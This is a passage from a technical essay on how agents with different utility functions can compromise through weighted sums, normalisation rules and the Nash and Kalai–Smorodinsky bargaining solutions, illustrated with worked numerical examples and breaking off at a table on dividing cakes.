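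The loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the ratios, so halving the gap removes three quarters of the loss. Ratios of 1.82 and 2.02 would lose only 0.01. Not cooperating at all is equivalent to using ratios of 0 and 3.16, which loses 2.5. With a common ratio of 1.58, Bob would get the same 3.16 as he does alone, and Alice would get 12.5 instead of 10.

Common weights don't make Alice and Bob divide their resources in the same proportions. At a ratio of 1.92, each spends about 1.84 units on Bob's goals. Alice therefore keeps most of her resources for her own goals, while Bob gives 3.16 of his 5 units to hers. Oesterheld similarly notes that impartial weights do not make every agent equally likely to work for her own values. If an agent is very unsure what another agent wants, that agent's utility function will influence her less, even if she gives it a high weight.

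### Exchange rates among many agents

Before Oesterheld and Treutlein wrote, Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *In the Pareto-optimised crowd, be sure to know your place*, had proved a related result for agents who bargain in pairs. Three players meet two at a time, and each pair plays one game whose payoffs do not depend on the other games. The two players in a game agree on a relative weight and maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. Player 2 counts θ₁₂ times as much as player 1 in their game. Player 3 counts θ₂₃ times as much as player 2, and player 1 counts θ₃₁ times as much as player 3. If the frontiers are smooth and contain no straight segments, the three games together have a Pareto optimal outcome exactly when

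θ₁₂ × θ₂₃ × θ₃₁ = 1

Armstrong compares these weights to currency exchange rates. The pound-to-dollar and dollar-to-euro rates together determine the euro-to-pound rate.

Suppose all three weights are 2, so their product is 8. The outcome of each game is Pareto optimal for its two players. But in the first game, player 2 could give up a tiny amount of utility and player 1 would gain about twice as much. Player 3 could do the same for player 2 in the second game, and player 1 for player 3 in the third. Everyone would then give up the tiny amount once and receive about double. In Treutlein's theorem, the waste comes from agents disagreeing about the weights. Here every pair agrees, but there is still waste because the three pairs' weights are inconsistent with one another. Armstrong extends the result to a circle of any number of players, each of whom plays a game with the next.

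The commenter Psychohistorian objected that players care about their own utility, not Pareto optimality, and that if they could trade freely, every outcome would be Pareto optimal. Armstrong answered that each game could itself be a trade, and that three trades can each be Pareto optimal for the two people involved without being Pareto optimal for all three. A negotiation among all three players would remove the waste, so the result matters mainly where agents negotiate only in pairs or cannot negotiate at all.

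Psychohistorian also thought that requiring a product of 1 was arbitrary, since utilities have no natural units. That objection fails because changing the unit of player 1's utility function raises one of the three weights and lowers another by the same factor, so the product stays the same.

### Where different weights do no harm

Treutlein's theorem requires smooth frontiers, and many simple problems don't have them. For example, Oesterheld's suffering reducer and art lover would still help each other if he gave her utility half the weight of his own and she gave his a tenth of the weight of hers. Each would then get 100, which is Pareto optimal even though their weights differ. When agents have only a few options, their frontiers have corners, and at a corner many different weights lead to the same choice. Treutlein accepts that agents with slightly different weights can still reach a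 Pareto optimal outcome at a corner.

Bob's budget has the same effect. He spends all 5 units on himself at any ratio of 3.16 or more, so he spends the same at a ratio of 4 as at 40.

Corners make some biases harmless but never advantageous. Armstrong shows that when players at a corner reach a Pareto optimal outcome with weights that don't fit together, weights that do fit together would have produced the same outcome. Corners also matter less when one list of weights has to cover many decisions. In the repeated choice between keeping 1 unit and giving *t*, each round has only two options, but any change in the weights between a half and 1 alters what the agent does for some values of *t*. Will Sawin similarly argued in a comment on Armstrong's article that if every choice comes up with some probability, two different weightings cannot lead to the same outcome. So biased weights may be harmless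 in a single donation game but are likely to be wasteful as a general policy.

The assumption of separability is harder to do without. Suppose Bob's utility were √(2(*x* + *y*)), so that only the total spent on him mattered. With ratios of 1 and 2.84, Bob would spend about 4.03 units on himself, and Alice would add nothing. Her utility would be 10.97 and his would be 2.84. This is Pareto optimal despite the large gap between their ratios, because it makes no difference which of them spends a unit on Bob, so they have nothing to swap. Common weights could lead to waste here, because they fix only the total to spend on Bob, and Alice and Bob might each spend that full amount.

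Treutlein's theorem also assumes that the agents know who the others are, what they want and what they can do. In his model with uncertainty, an agent's expected gain depends on the probabilities she assigns to the other agents' types, and differences between the agents' beliefs can reduce the gains from trade.

### Common weights need not be impartial

Every common ratio up to 3.16 gives Alice and Bob a Pareto optimal outcome, including a ratio of 0.5, which leaves Bob with less than a third of what he would have without cooperating. The argument from efficiency therefore cannot establish Oesterheld's claim that everyone should maximise the same *impartially* weighted sum.

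Some common lists are also worse for an agent than a biased compromise. Bob gets 3.84 when the agents use ratios of 1 and 2.84, but only 2 when both use a ratio of 1. There is a common ratio that both agents would prefer to the biased compromise, such as one slightly above 1.92, but they still have to find it.

The argument about trading again has the same gap. After the biased compromise, Alice maximises her own utility plus Bob's, and Bob maximises Alice's utility plus 2.84 times his own. They could compromise again by adding these two functions, which gives a common ratio of 1.92. But if they count Alice's function three times as much as Bob's, the ratio is 1.46 and Bob gets 2.92, less than he would get alone. In both cases they end up with common weights and nothing left to trade.

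Perplexed, another commenter on Armstrong's article, raised the problem for three players who divide a jackpot by majority vote. They can split it evenly between any two of them or among all three, and the three-way split makes the jackpot 5% larger. Two players still do better by leaving out the third, because each gets 50% of the original jackpot rather than 35%. This outcome is Pareto optimal, and Perplexed found that it maximises a weighted sum of the players' utilities with weights of 49, 49 and 2. Armstrong agreed that the weights "don't have to be fair or nice". An anonymous commenter asked how the players would decide what their utilities are worth relative to each other, which the theorem does not explain.

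To show that common weights should also be impartial, we need a further premise, that the weights must come from a rule every collaborator has reason to adopt. When agents' decisions are correlated, the correlation itself partly supports this premise. If Alice decides to count her own utility function double, agents who reason as she does will count their own double, not hers. Everyone then uses different weights, which brings back the waste that common weights avoid. She can expect everyone to use the same weights only if the rule gives the same weights whoever applies it.

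A rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it can still favour one agent, as "maximise Alice's utility function" does. It can do so even without naming anyone, for instance by giving extra weight to agents whose utility rises in proportion to their resources, if Alice is the only one. Bob has no reason to adopt either rule, so Alice's adopting one is poor evidence that he will. Oesterheld says much the same about one proposal for fixing the units of utility functions. If an agent accepts it because she knows that it favours her, she learns little from her choice about what agents who know that it harms them will do. He also warns that if she uses such a trick to shut others out, that is evidence that others are shutting her out in other ways. As a practical test, he suggests asking whether collaborators with different values would plausibly arrive at the same decision.

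Agents who can sign a binding contract need this premise less. If Bob has no better offer, Alice could hold out for a ratio of 1.6, which gives her 12.44 and him 3.2. Bob has reason to sign, but only because his bargaining position is weak, and once he signs, both use the same ratio. Agents who cannot communicate cannot press for better terms in this way.

Treutlein requires that everyone gain from a compromise, since rational agents would otherwise refuse to take part. This limits Alice and Bob to ratios between 1.58 and 2.24. Near the bottom of that range, Alice gets almost 12.5 and Bob gains almost nothing, while near the top, Bob gets almost 4.47 and Alice gains almost nothing. To choose a ratio in between, they need a rule for comparing their utilities or for dividing the gains.

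## Equal weights and the common scale they need

The simplest candidate for an impartial rule is to give every collaborator's utility function the same weight. Harsanyi published an argument for equal weights in 1953, two years before his theorem about weighted sums.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi imagined an observer who must rank social arrangements before he learns which member of society he will be, and who believes he is equally likely to be any of them. If he maximises expected utility, he rates an arrangement by the average of the utilities he would have in each person's place. If the number of people is fixed, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest sum, so the observer gives everyone equal weight.

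Suppose the observer has an even chance of being Carol, who likes the sea best, or Dan, who likes home best. The park then gives the observer an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65. The sea and home each give 0.5, so the observer sends Carol and Dan to the park.

John Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, but in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he denied that they should treat themselves as equally likely to be anyone. They don't know who they are, and they have no basis for assigning any probabilities, including equal ones. They also choose only once, for their whole lives, and anyone who gambles on a high average may end up badly off. Rawls thought they would instead make the worst position as good as possible.

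Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody could live by such a rule. A New Yorker with a dull job and an offer of a much better one in Chicago would have to stay, because the flight might crash. This is a good objection to always preparing for the worst, but it does not show that the chances behind the veil are equal. Rawls's rule is also no easier to apply to agents with different goals than adding their utilities. To find the worst position, they have to compare how well off they are, while adding utilities only requires them to compare gains and losses.

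Even if we grant the equal chances, the observer cannot choose using Carol's and Dan's rankings alone. *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) describes the premise that ties the observer to real people, which Harsanyi called the Principle of Acceptance. Under this premise, if the observer knew he would be Carol, he would rank outcomes as Carol does, and likewise for Dan. But he may have to choose between the sea and home without knowing which of them he will be. At the sea, he may be Carol on her best day or Dan on his worst, and at home he may be Carol on her worst day or Dan on his best. He has to judge whether the sea matters more to Carol than home does to Dan, and he can't learn that from their separate rankings. The calculation above gave 0.5 for both options only because it used scales on which each person's best day was worth 1.

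Harsanyi believed that anyone could make such judgements by imagining life with another person's circumstances and tastes, and that everyone who did it properly would reach the same result. According to *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021), this assumption is much disputed. In a later statement quoted by Oesterheld, Harsanyi describes the units as equal "as judged by individual *j*". Agreement matters a great deal for a compromise, because if Alice and Bob judge differently, each will maximise what she or he considers an equally weighted sum, and their weights will differ.

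### What "equal" leaves undecided

With a weight of 1 on each utility function as originally written, Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 2. Measuring Bob's utility in hundredths multiplies all his numbers by 100. The equally weighted sum is then highest when both spend everything on Bob, which gives Alice 0 and Bob about 7.63 in the original units. Any compromise between these extremes also results from equal weights under some choice of units.

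Oesterheld therefore regards giving up weights in favour of a common scale as passing the buck, because someone still has to choose the scale.

### Whether utilities can be compared

Economists have long doubted that there is a fact about how one person's utility compares with another's. Lionel Robbins argued in 1938 that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical principle, which science cannot demonstrate. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) reports a broad consensus that any systematic comparison needs a normative judgement from outside the theory.

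Some economists have tried to measure utility directly. Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest difference a person can notice should count equally for everyone. More recently, others have used people's answers to survey questions about happiness. Fleurbaey and Zuber observe that both methods require one person's perceptions to be comparable with another's. The methods are also of little use for a compromise between agents who can't question one another and may care about things they will never perceive.

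Ken Binmore has instead defended inferring the comparison from a planner's choices. If she is indifferent between giving Carol 0.2 units of utility and giving Dan 0.1, she evidently counts Dan's units double. But as Karni and Weymark note, the weights we infer depend on which version of each utility function we started with, so we can't use them to determine which version is right. Collaborators would also have to infer their exchange rate from the same choices they are trying to make.

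Caradonna and Raines ask when it is at least coherent to treat several utility functions as having the same unit. Their guiding example is money in a simple economy. If everyone's utility rises by exactly 1 whenever they get another dollar, however much they already have, we can measure all their gains in dollars. Any adjustable change to the state of the world could replace the dollar, provided that a change of size *s* followed by one of size *t* is equivalent to a single change of size *s* + *t*. The change provides a common unit if a change of size *t* always raises everyone's utility by *t*.

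When agents choose among gambles, the change can be a shift of probability from some outcomes to others. Carol and Dan would both rather go to the park than toss a coin to decide between the sea and home, so our unit could be a shift of probability from the coin toss to the park. A complete shift raises Carol's utility by 0.2 and Dan's by 0.1. To make it equal 1 for both, we multiply Carol's utility by 5 and Dan's by 10. We could also use a gamble with slightly different odds.

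| Gamble that loses probability to the park | Carol's gain | Dan's gain | Dan's weight, if Carol's is 1 | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sea, 50% home | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | Home |
| 55% sea, 45% home | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | Park |
| 65% sea, 35% home | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Sea |

Each row uses a unit that both agents accept as a good, but they end up in a different place in each row. We can get any ratio of weights by varying the odds. A common unit therefore makes the comparison coherent but doesn't settle it. Caradonna and Raines themselves say that choosing among units takes further economic or normative considerations.

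Caradonna and Raines's result puts several familiar rules in one framework. They consider agents who choose among gambles for money and who agree about the best and worst prizes. If the common unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, the planner adds the agents' utilities after putting each on a scale from 0 to 1. Other shifts that everyone likes produce other weighted sums of the kind Harsanyi described. If the unit is a proportional increase in the probability of every prize but the worst, the planner multiplies utilities, as in the Nash bargaining solution. They prove that when preferences are varied enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones.

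There may also be no common unit. If Carol and Dan could choose only between the sea and home, every change that one liked would be bad for the other, so they would have no unit to share. Agents with opposed goals can share a unit only if some change is good for all of them.

### Range normalisation

The best-known way to fix the units is *range normalisation*, which gives each agent's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best outcome a utility of 1:

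normalised utility = (u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

Adding the results with equal weights is called *relative utilitarianism*, a name that Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens used in 1999. Kenneth Arrow had discussed the idea in 1951 and credited it to Abraham Kaplan. Our scales for Carol and Dan are already normalised this way, so under relative utilitarianism they go to the park.

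Karni and Weymark derive the rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. If Carol finds the park exactly as good as a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home, then going to the park instead of staying at home is worth as much to her as a 70-percentage-point increase in the chance of the sea, her best outcome. Under their impartiality axiom, if two agents have opposite and equally strong preferences between two gambles and everybody else is indifferent, the compromise must rank the gambles equally.

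The sea is Carol's best outcome and Dan's worst, and home is the reverse. Their preferences are opposed and equally strong, so the compromise must rank the sea and home equally. By Harsanyi's theorem, the compromise assigns *w*₁ to the sea and *w*₂ to home, apart from a constant added to both. The two weights must therefore be equal, which completes the proof for Carol and Dan.

In a larger group, we need a pair of gambles that only Carol and Dan care about. Karni and Weymark assume that for each agent there is a choice between two gambles that only she cares about. Suppose only Carol cares about the choice between P and P′, and she prefers P. Suppose also that only Dan cares about the choice between Q and Q′, and he prefers Q′. If Carol's preference is stronger, we can weaken it by mixing some P′ into P until it matches Dan's. Then we compare a coin toss between P and Q with a coin toss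 between P′ and Q′. Carol prefers the first toss and Dan prefers the second by the same amount, so their weights must be equal. The assumption fails if two agents have the same utility function, because then neither has a preference that the other lacks.

Karni and Weymark use the theorem to answer a criticism that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont discussed in 1998, that Harsanyi's weights could differ for every list of utility functions. Once the functions are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the impartiality axiom makes the weights equal for every list that meets the assumptions, without any axiom that compares one list with another.

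Dhillon and Mertens reached the same rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow required that the ranking of two options not depend on any other options. Dhillon and Mertens required this only when the other options are redundant, meaning that everyone is indifferent between them and some gamble among the remaining options. For example, if Carol and Dan are both indifferent between the cinema and a coin toss between the sea and home, then removing the cinema must not change the compromise ranking of the remaining options. Range normalisation satisfies this condition because removing a redundant option cannot change anyone's best or worst outcome.

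These theorems make range normalisation look less arbitrary, but they depend on a judgement about which preferences count as equally strong. Karni and Weymark acknowledge this. They say that a difference in probability is a natural measure of strength and easy to calculate with, and that mixing gambles preserves equality between two opposed claims. But they call these arguments contentious and do not claim that their theorem gives a compelling reason to adopt the rule. Appealing to the impartiality axiom would beg the question against someone who thinks Alice's worst-to-best difference should count for more than Bob's.

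### Which outcomes count

The scale depends on the best and worst outcomes, so the choice can depend on which outcomes are listed. Suppose Carol and Dan add a trip to the mountains. For Carol, it is twice as far above staying home as the sea is, while Dan likes it no better than the sea. On the new scale, the sea is worth 0.5 to Carol and the park 0.35. The sum for the park falls from 1.3 to 0.95, below home's 1. If the mountain road is then closed, Carol and Dan stay at home, although neither has changed their mind about the park. Karni and Weymark describe a reversal of this kind and accept that it is arguably a defect of the rule.

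Carol would have done better not to mention the mountains, so agents who can communicate have an incentive to hide what they most want. Agents who can't communicate must all draw up the same list of options, and it is unclear whether that list should include everything physically possible, everything the collaborators could achieve together, or only what they might realistically do. Some utility functions can also take arbitrarily high values, and Oesterheld points out that these can't be put on a scale from 0 to 1.

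The list can also be too short. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of a rich person and a poor person who face gambles over a single dollar. If the list contains only winning and not winning the dollar, range normalisation counts the dollar equally for both.

Fleurbaey and Zuber raise another problem, with attitudes to risk. Take two people whose utility depends only on their consumption. The more cautious person's utility rises steeply at first and then flattens out. If both utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, extra consumption therefore counts for more if it goes to her when both are poor, and for less when both are rich. The level at which this switches depends on the exact shapes of the two curves. Fleurbaey and Zuber would instead scale utilities so that a small increase in consumption at the poverty line counts equally for everyone. Anyone below the line then has priority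 over anyone above it, provided that both are averse to risk. This is reasonable for social policy, but the poverty line has no obvious counterpart for agents who want things as different as art and the reduction of suffering.

### Who loses under range normalisation

Oesterheld's main objection is that some agents have no reason to accept a compromise based on range normalisation, because it can leave them worse off than if they had not cooperated. His example is a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences. If their preferences get equal weight, the millionaire may have to devote half of her fortune to the beggar's wishes, and the beggar has little to give in return. Range normalisation depends only on what could happen to each of them, not on who owns the resources.

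Alice can also end up worse off than without cooperation if Bob is poor enough. Suppose Bob has only 1 unit of resources instead of 5. Together they could spend at most 11 units on Alice, so her utility runs from 0 to 11. Bob's runs from 0 to √20 + √2, or about 5.89. Range normalisation therefore gives Bob's utility function 11/5.89, or about 1.87, times the weight of Alice's. With these weights, Alice spends about 1.75 units on Bob, and he spends his whole unit on himself. Alice's utility falls from 10 without cooperation to 8.25, while Bob's rises from 1.41 to 3.28.

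Yet both of them could have gained. If Alice spent 0.2 units on Bob and he spent 0.3 on her, she would get 10.1 and he would get about 1.82. So the choice of weights harms Alice, and it does so whenever Bob has less than about 3.6 units.

Oesterheld argues that equal resources do not remove the problem. His example has two equally powerful agents whose utility functions both run from 0 to 1. The first cares above all about a state of the world that is very rarely attainable, and hardly distinguishes between any other states. The second divides all states into good and bad, and most decisions affect how likely a good one is. In an ordinary decision, the options might differ in utility by 0.3 for the second agent and only 0.01 for the first, so the compromise favours the second. The first agent has as much influence only when the rare state comes within reach. It may spend nearly all its time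 working for the second agent's goals and get little back.

### Variance normalisation

If an agent has too little influence because her utility is usually close to the same value, we could measure how much it typically varies instead of looking at its extremes. *Variance normalisation* does this by dividing each utility function by its standard deviation:

normalised utility = u / σ

Dividing each agent's utility by its standard deviation σ gives it a variance of 1. The variance is the average squared distance between an agent's utility and its mean, and σ is the square root of the variance. To calculate σ, we need a list of options and a probability for each.

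Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for variance normalisation in 2013, and William MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord developed the case for it in 2020. They treat the compromise as a kind of vote in which each player submits a utility function. According to Treutlein, their result shows that, under fairly strong assumptions of ignorance, variance normalisation makes every player equally likely to change which option comes out best. Oesterheld calls this a promising line of research and says that, under Cotton-Barratt's assumptions, no other normalisation gives all players the same voting power.

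A simple case shows where the variance comes from. Suppose a large group must choose between two options drawn at random. After normalisation, one member prefers the first option by an amount *d*. She changes the result if the others together prefer the second option by less than *d*. If she knows nothing about how their preferences relate to hers, her chance of changing the result is roughly proportional to *d*. She gains *d* when she does, so her expected gain from voting is proportional to *d*². The average of *d*² over random pairs of options is twice the variance of her utility, so members whose utilities have the same variance can expect the same gain from voting, measured in normalised units.

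The calculation assumes that no member is a large part of the group, that the options are drawn from a distribution everyone accepts, and that no member knows whether the others tend to agree with her. A member whose values are common will often get her way without casting the deciding vote, and one whose values most others oppose will seldom cast it.

Variance normalisation gives more influence to an agent whose goal few options achieve. Suppose one option in a hundred brings about the first agent's favourite state, worth 1 to him, and the others are worth practically 0. Half of the options are worth 1 to the second agent, and the rest are worth 0. The standard deviations of their utilities are about 0.1 and 0.5. Dividing each agent's utilities by his standard deviation makes the first agent's favourite state worth about 10 and a good option for the second agent worth 2. When the rare state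 is attainable, the first agent gets his way, whereas under range normalisation the two would be tied.

The two agents still don't have the same chance of changing a decision. In the simple case above, that chance is proportional to the average size of *d*, not of *d*². The agent with the yes-or-no goal would change the result about five times as often as the agent with the rare goal, but would gain about a fifth as much each time. Equal variance gives them equal chances only if their utilities have similar distributions.

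Variance normalisation is also more sensitive than range normalisation to how we describe the options. Adding the cinema to Carol and Dan's list changes the standard deviation of both their utilities, even though the cinema is redundant. If they listed ten almost identical beaches instead of one, the sea would count ten times in the calculation unless they adjusted the probabilities.

### Alice and Bob under each rule

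To compare the rules, we return Bob's resources to 5 units. As before, if both agents put *r* times as much weight on Bob's utility function as on Alice's, she gets 15 − *r*² and he gets 2*r*.

For range normalisation, Alice's utility runs from 0 to 15 and Bob's from 0 to √20 + √10, or about 7.63. Alice's range is about 1.96 times Bob's.

Variance normalisation requires a distribution. Suppose each agent is equally likely to spend any amount on Bob, from nothing to everything, independently of the other. The variance of Alice's utility is then 100/12 + 25/12, or about 10.42, and the variance of Bob's is 10/9 + 5/9, or about 1.67. The ratio of the standard deviations is √(10.42/1.67) = 2.5.

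| | Ratio *r* | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | | 10 | 3.16 | |
| Equal weights, original units | 1 | 14 | 2 | Alice only |
| Range normalisation | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 | Both |
| Variance normalisation, any amount equally likely | 2.5 | 8.75 | 5 | Bob only |
| Variance normalisation, all or nothing | 2.04 | 10.83 | 4.08 | Both |

Alice loses under variance normalisation because Bob's utility varies little. It rises quickly with the first units spent on him and slowly after that, so most random allocations leave him somewhere in the middle of his range. Dividing his utility by its small standard deviation then gives him a large weight.

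In the last row, each agent spends everything on Alice or everything on Bob, with equal probability. Bob's utility now varies much more, the ratio falls to 2.04, and both agents gain. Their preferences, resources and opportunities are unchanged. Only the probabilities we used to measure the variance have changed, and these are not predictions of what Alice and Bob will do, since both intend to follow the compromise.

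Range normalisation does well here, but not by design, since it ignores the disagreement point. As shown earlier, it would leave Alice worse off than not cooperating if Bob had less than about 3.6 units. If we counted only the outcomes that both agents like at least as much as not cooperating, Alice's utility would run from 10 to 12.5 and Bob's from 3.16 to 4.47. The ratio would then be about 1.91, which gives Alice 11.36 and Bob 3.82. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from bargaining theory, measures each agent's prospects over a similar interval.

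### Equal influence and equal gain

Treutlein rejects variance normalisation because it can make a player worse off, and he supports this with a small game. Player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to raise player 2's by 3. Player 2 can either do what is best for himself or choose an action that lowers his own utility by 1 and player 1's by 3. If both do what is best for themselves, both get 0. Treutlein finds that the two utility functions have the same variance if all four combinations of actions are equally likely, so variance normalisation weights them equally. The sum is then highest when player 1 makes her sacrifice and player 2 does what is best for himself, which gives them −1 and 3.

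Player 1 loses, but she could not have gained under any rule, because her utility without a compromise is 0, the highest that any outcome gives her. Range normalisation picks the same outcome, since both utility functions have a range of 4. Treutlein assumes elsewhere in his model that everyone can gain from cooperation, and says that it makes no sense for players who can't gain to take part. By that standard, player 1 should not have been in the compromise. The example of Alice and Bob is a stronger test, because many ratios would have left both of them better off and variance normalisation can still choose one that doesn't.

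A defender of variance normalisation could reply that the rule isn't meant for cases like these two examples. Equal voting power concerns what agents can expect over many decisions when they don't know which options will come up or what the others want. Specifying Alice's and Bob's utility functions and resources removes that ignorance. An agent who loses in one decision may gain more in others, so a single loss doesn't make the rule unfair, just as an election isn't unfair because somebody lost it.

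The reply has some force against a single small game. Treutlein answers that even agents who know very little have some beliefs about whether the compromise will benefit them, and that rational agents will refuse it if they expect it not to. Whether they expect to gain depends on what they know when they choose the weights. But the millionaire almost certainly knows that she is rich. If she adopts a rule that gives her and the beggar equal influence over every decision, she gives up half the control of her fortune in exchange for half the control of his few coins. She has no reason to expect this to even out, however many decisions follow.

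An equal say is natural for voters, who decide how to use something that already belongs to all of them, but collaborators bring their own resources and can each decline to take part. Normalisation doesn't account for what they would have if they declined, so it doesn't ensure that everyone gains. Treutlein suspects that every method that starts by normalising utility functions may have this problem. He prefers to first choose an outcome on the Pareto frontier, taking the disagreement point into account, and then work out which weights would have led to it.

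## Weights derived from a bargaining solution

When the frontier is smooth, we can easily work out the weights from an outcome. Any common ratio *r* gives Alice 15 − *r*² and Bob 2*r*, so if they settle on 11.76 for Alice and 3.6 for Bob, the ratio must be 1.8. They can then act separately on this ratio, as if they had chosen it at the start. Choosing the outcome is harder because both gain at any ratio between 1.58 and 2.24, but Alice wants the lowest ratio possible and Bob the highest.

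Since 1950, economists have approached such questions by listing conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and looking for a rule that meets them all. Treutlein recommends this literature even to agents who can't communicate, because other agents are more likely to find a rule if it rests on a few plausible conditions.

### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains from cooperation. If *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the agents' utilities at the disagreement point, they should choose the outcome with the highest value of

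(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

among the outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

The product of Alice's and Bob's gains is (5 − *r*²)(2*r* − √10). It is highest where 3*r*² − √10 *r* − 5 = 0, which gives *r* = (√10 + √70)/6, or about 1.92. Alice then gets 11.31, a gain of 1.31, and Bob gets 3.84, a gain of 0.68. The product is about 0.89, compared with 0.77 at *r* = 1.8 and 0.75 at *r* = 2.05.

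The units of the utility functions make no difference here. If we measure Bob's utility in hundredths, every product becomes 100 times larger, so the same outcome still has the highest product. The zero points don't matter either, because adding a constant to Bob's utility function adds the same constant to his disagreement utility.

Treutlein lists four conditions that a bargaining solution should meet: no agent ends up below the disagreement point, the outcome is Pareto optimal, rescaling a utility function doesn't change the outcome, and it doesn't matter which agent we call player 1. Many rules meet all four. Nash added a fifth condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that if agents would choose an outcome from a set of options, they still choose it after some of the other options are removed.

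Only Nash's solution meets all five conditions. To prove this for two agents, we can choose units in which each agent gains exactly 1 at the Nash outcome. The gains from any attainable outcome then add up to at most 2, because otherwise the agents could mix a small probability of that outcome into the Nash outcome and raise the product of their gains above 1. So every outcome that both would accept lies in a triangle where neither gain is negative and the two add up to at most 2. If the agents could reach every point in this triangle, their positions would be identical, so they should gain equally, and by Pareto optimality each should gain 1. By the fifth condition, each should still gain 1 after we remove the points that they can't actually reach.

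For more than two agents, Treutlein favours a condition from Terje Lensberg (1988) that can replace the fifth one. It says that if some agents accept their shares and the rest renegotiate over what is left, the rest should arrive at the same shares as before. Nash's solution meets this condition because, once some of the gains are fixed, the whole product is highest when the product of the remaining gains is highest.

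A model of haggling leads to the same rule. In a game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two players, here Alice and Bob, take turns making offers. Suppose that each rejection has a small probability *q* of ending the talks for good. Alice then offers Bob just enough to prevent a rejection, which is 1 − *q* times what he would gain from his own next offer, and Bob does the same for Alice. The two offers therefore have the same product of gains. As *q* shrinks, the offers move closer together and approach the agreement with the highest product.

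### The weights it implies

Raising anyone's gain by 1% raises the product by 1%, however large or small that gain is. At the Nash outcome, no small change can therefore raise one agent's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. An extra unit of utility is a larger percentage of a small gain than of a large one, so the weight of agent *i* is

wᵢ = 1 / (uᵢ − dᵢ)

Alice's weight is 1/1.31 and Bob's is 1/0.68. The ratio of his weight to hers is 1.31/0.68, or about 1.92, which matches the ratio we found by maximising the product.

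Each agent's gain multiplied by its weight equals 1, so all the agents gain equally in weighted terms. Oesterheld had similarly suggested that a neutral compromise should give every agent the same expected gain, so that it is equally attractive to all of them. He acknowledged that this requires comparing the agents' utilities, but pointed out that a bad comparison does less harm here than in an unweighted sum, because everyone still gains something.

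The example of Alice and Bob supports him. In the original units, their gains are equal at a ratio of about 2.03, where each gains 0.89. If we measure Bob's utility in hundredths, the gains are equal at a ratio of 1.59, where Alice gains 2.46 and Bob gains 2.46 hundredths. That is a poor deal for Bob, but maximising the unweighted sum in the same units would leave Alice with nothing.

Nash's solution supplies the units that Oesterheld's proposal lacks. In 1969, Lloyd Shapley suggested looking for weights under which the same outcome is efficient and divides the gains equally. Menahem Yaari used a similar idea in 1981 to connect utilitarian and egalitarian theories of justice. In a bargaining problem where the agents either all agree or all fall back on the disagreement point, this approach leads to Nash's solution.

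Suppose an outcome maximises a weighted sum of *n* agents' gains and gives each agent the same weighted gain, *c*. At any other outcome, the weighted gains add up to at most *nc*. Numbers with a given sum have their largest product when they are equal, so no other outcome has a higher product of weighted gains. The weights multiply every product by the same constant, so the outcome also maximises the product of the unweighted gains.

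This equality is not independent evidence that the outcome is fair, because we chose the units to make the gains equal. Suppose a woman and a man divide $100, and neither gets anything if they disagree. Her utility equals the number of dollars she gets, and his equals the square root of the number he gets. Nash's solution gives her $66.67 and him $33.33. Their weighted gains are equal, but he gets half as much money because he is more cautious about risk. Nash's solution treats that caution as part of his bargaining position, and someone who thinks the man's caution should not reduce his share will reject the solution.

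### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule that drops independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most controversial of Nash's conditions. If every outcome giving Alice more than 11.31 becomes impossible while Bob's options stay as good as they were, Nash's solution does not change, even though Alice can no longer hope for anything better.

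Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required *monotonicity*, meaning that an agent should not end up with less when new options appear and the best that the other agents could hope for stays the same. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose Carol and Dan face a new choice in which both get 0 if they disagree. One plan gives Carol 1 and Dan 0, another gives Carol 0 and Dan 1, and a third gives each of them 0.75. They can also randomise between plans. Nash's solution picks the third plan. If they then discover a plan that gives Carol 1 and Dan 0.7, Nash's solution switches to it, since 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. Dan's utility falls although neither has lost an option. But this is not obviously unreasonable, since Dan loses 0.05 while Carol gains 0.25.

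The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could get without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. After the discovery, Carol and Dan therefore randomise between the new plan and the one that gives Dan 1, and each expects about 0.77, up from 0.75. Alice could gain at most 2.5 and Bob at most 1.31. Each gets 52% of their own maximum at a ratio of about 1.92, which equals the Nash solution's ratio to two decimal places.

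This agreement is partly luck. Treutlein defines the rule using each agent's best outcome overall, including outcomes the other would refuse. Alice's best is then 15 and Bob's is 7.63, which raises the ratio to about 2.01 and gives Alice 10.96 and Bob 4.02. So agents who independently choose the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still need to use the same version of it.

Treutlein considers it less suitable than Nash's solution for distant collaborators. He does not accept that an agent deserves more because her best possible outcome is better. He associates fairness with dividing the gains equally or according to power, and thinks an equal division only makes sense if the agents share a currency, such as money, that they all value equally. His objection also applies to interpreting the equal weighted gains in Nash's solution as an equal division.

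### Dividing the cakes

Weights derived from an outcome do not always give agents enough information to reach it. Oesterheld describes three players who can send one another pieces of cake. Their decisions are strongly correlated and they know one another's tastes, but they can't communicate, and each has to send her pieces before receiving any. In the table, *s* and *v* are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake a player ends up with.

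| | Cakes owned | Utility function | Utility of own cakes |
|---|---|---|---|
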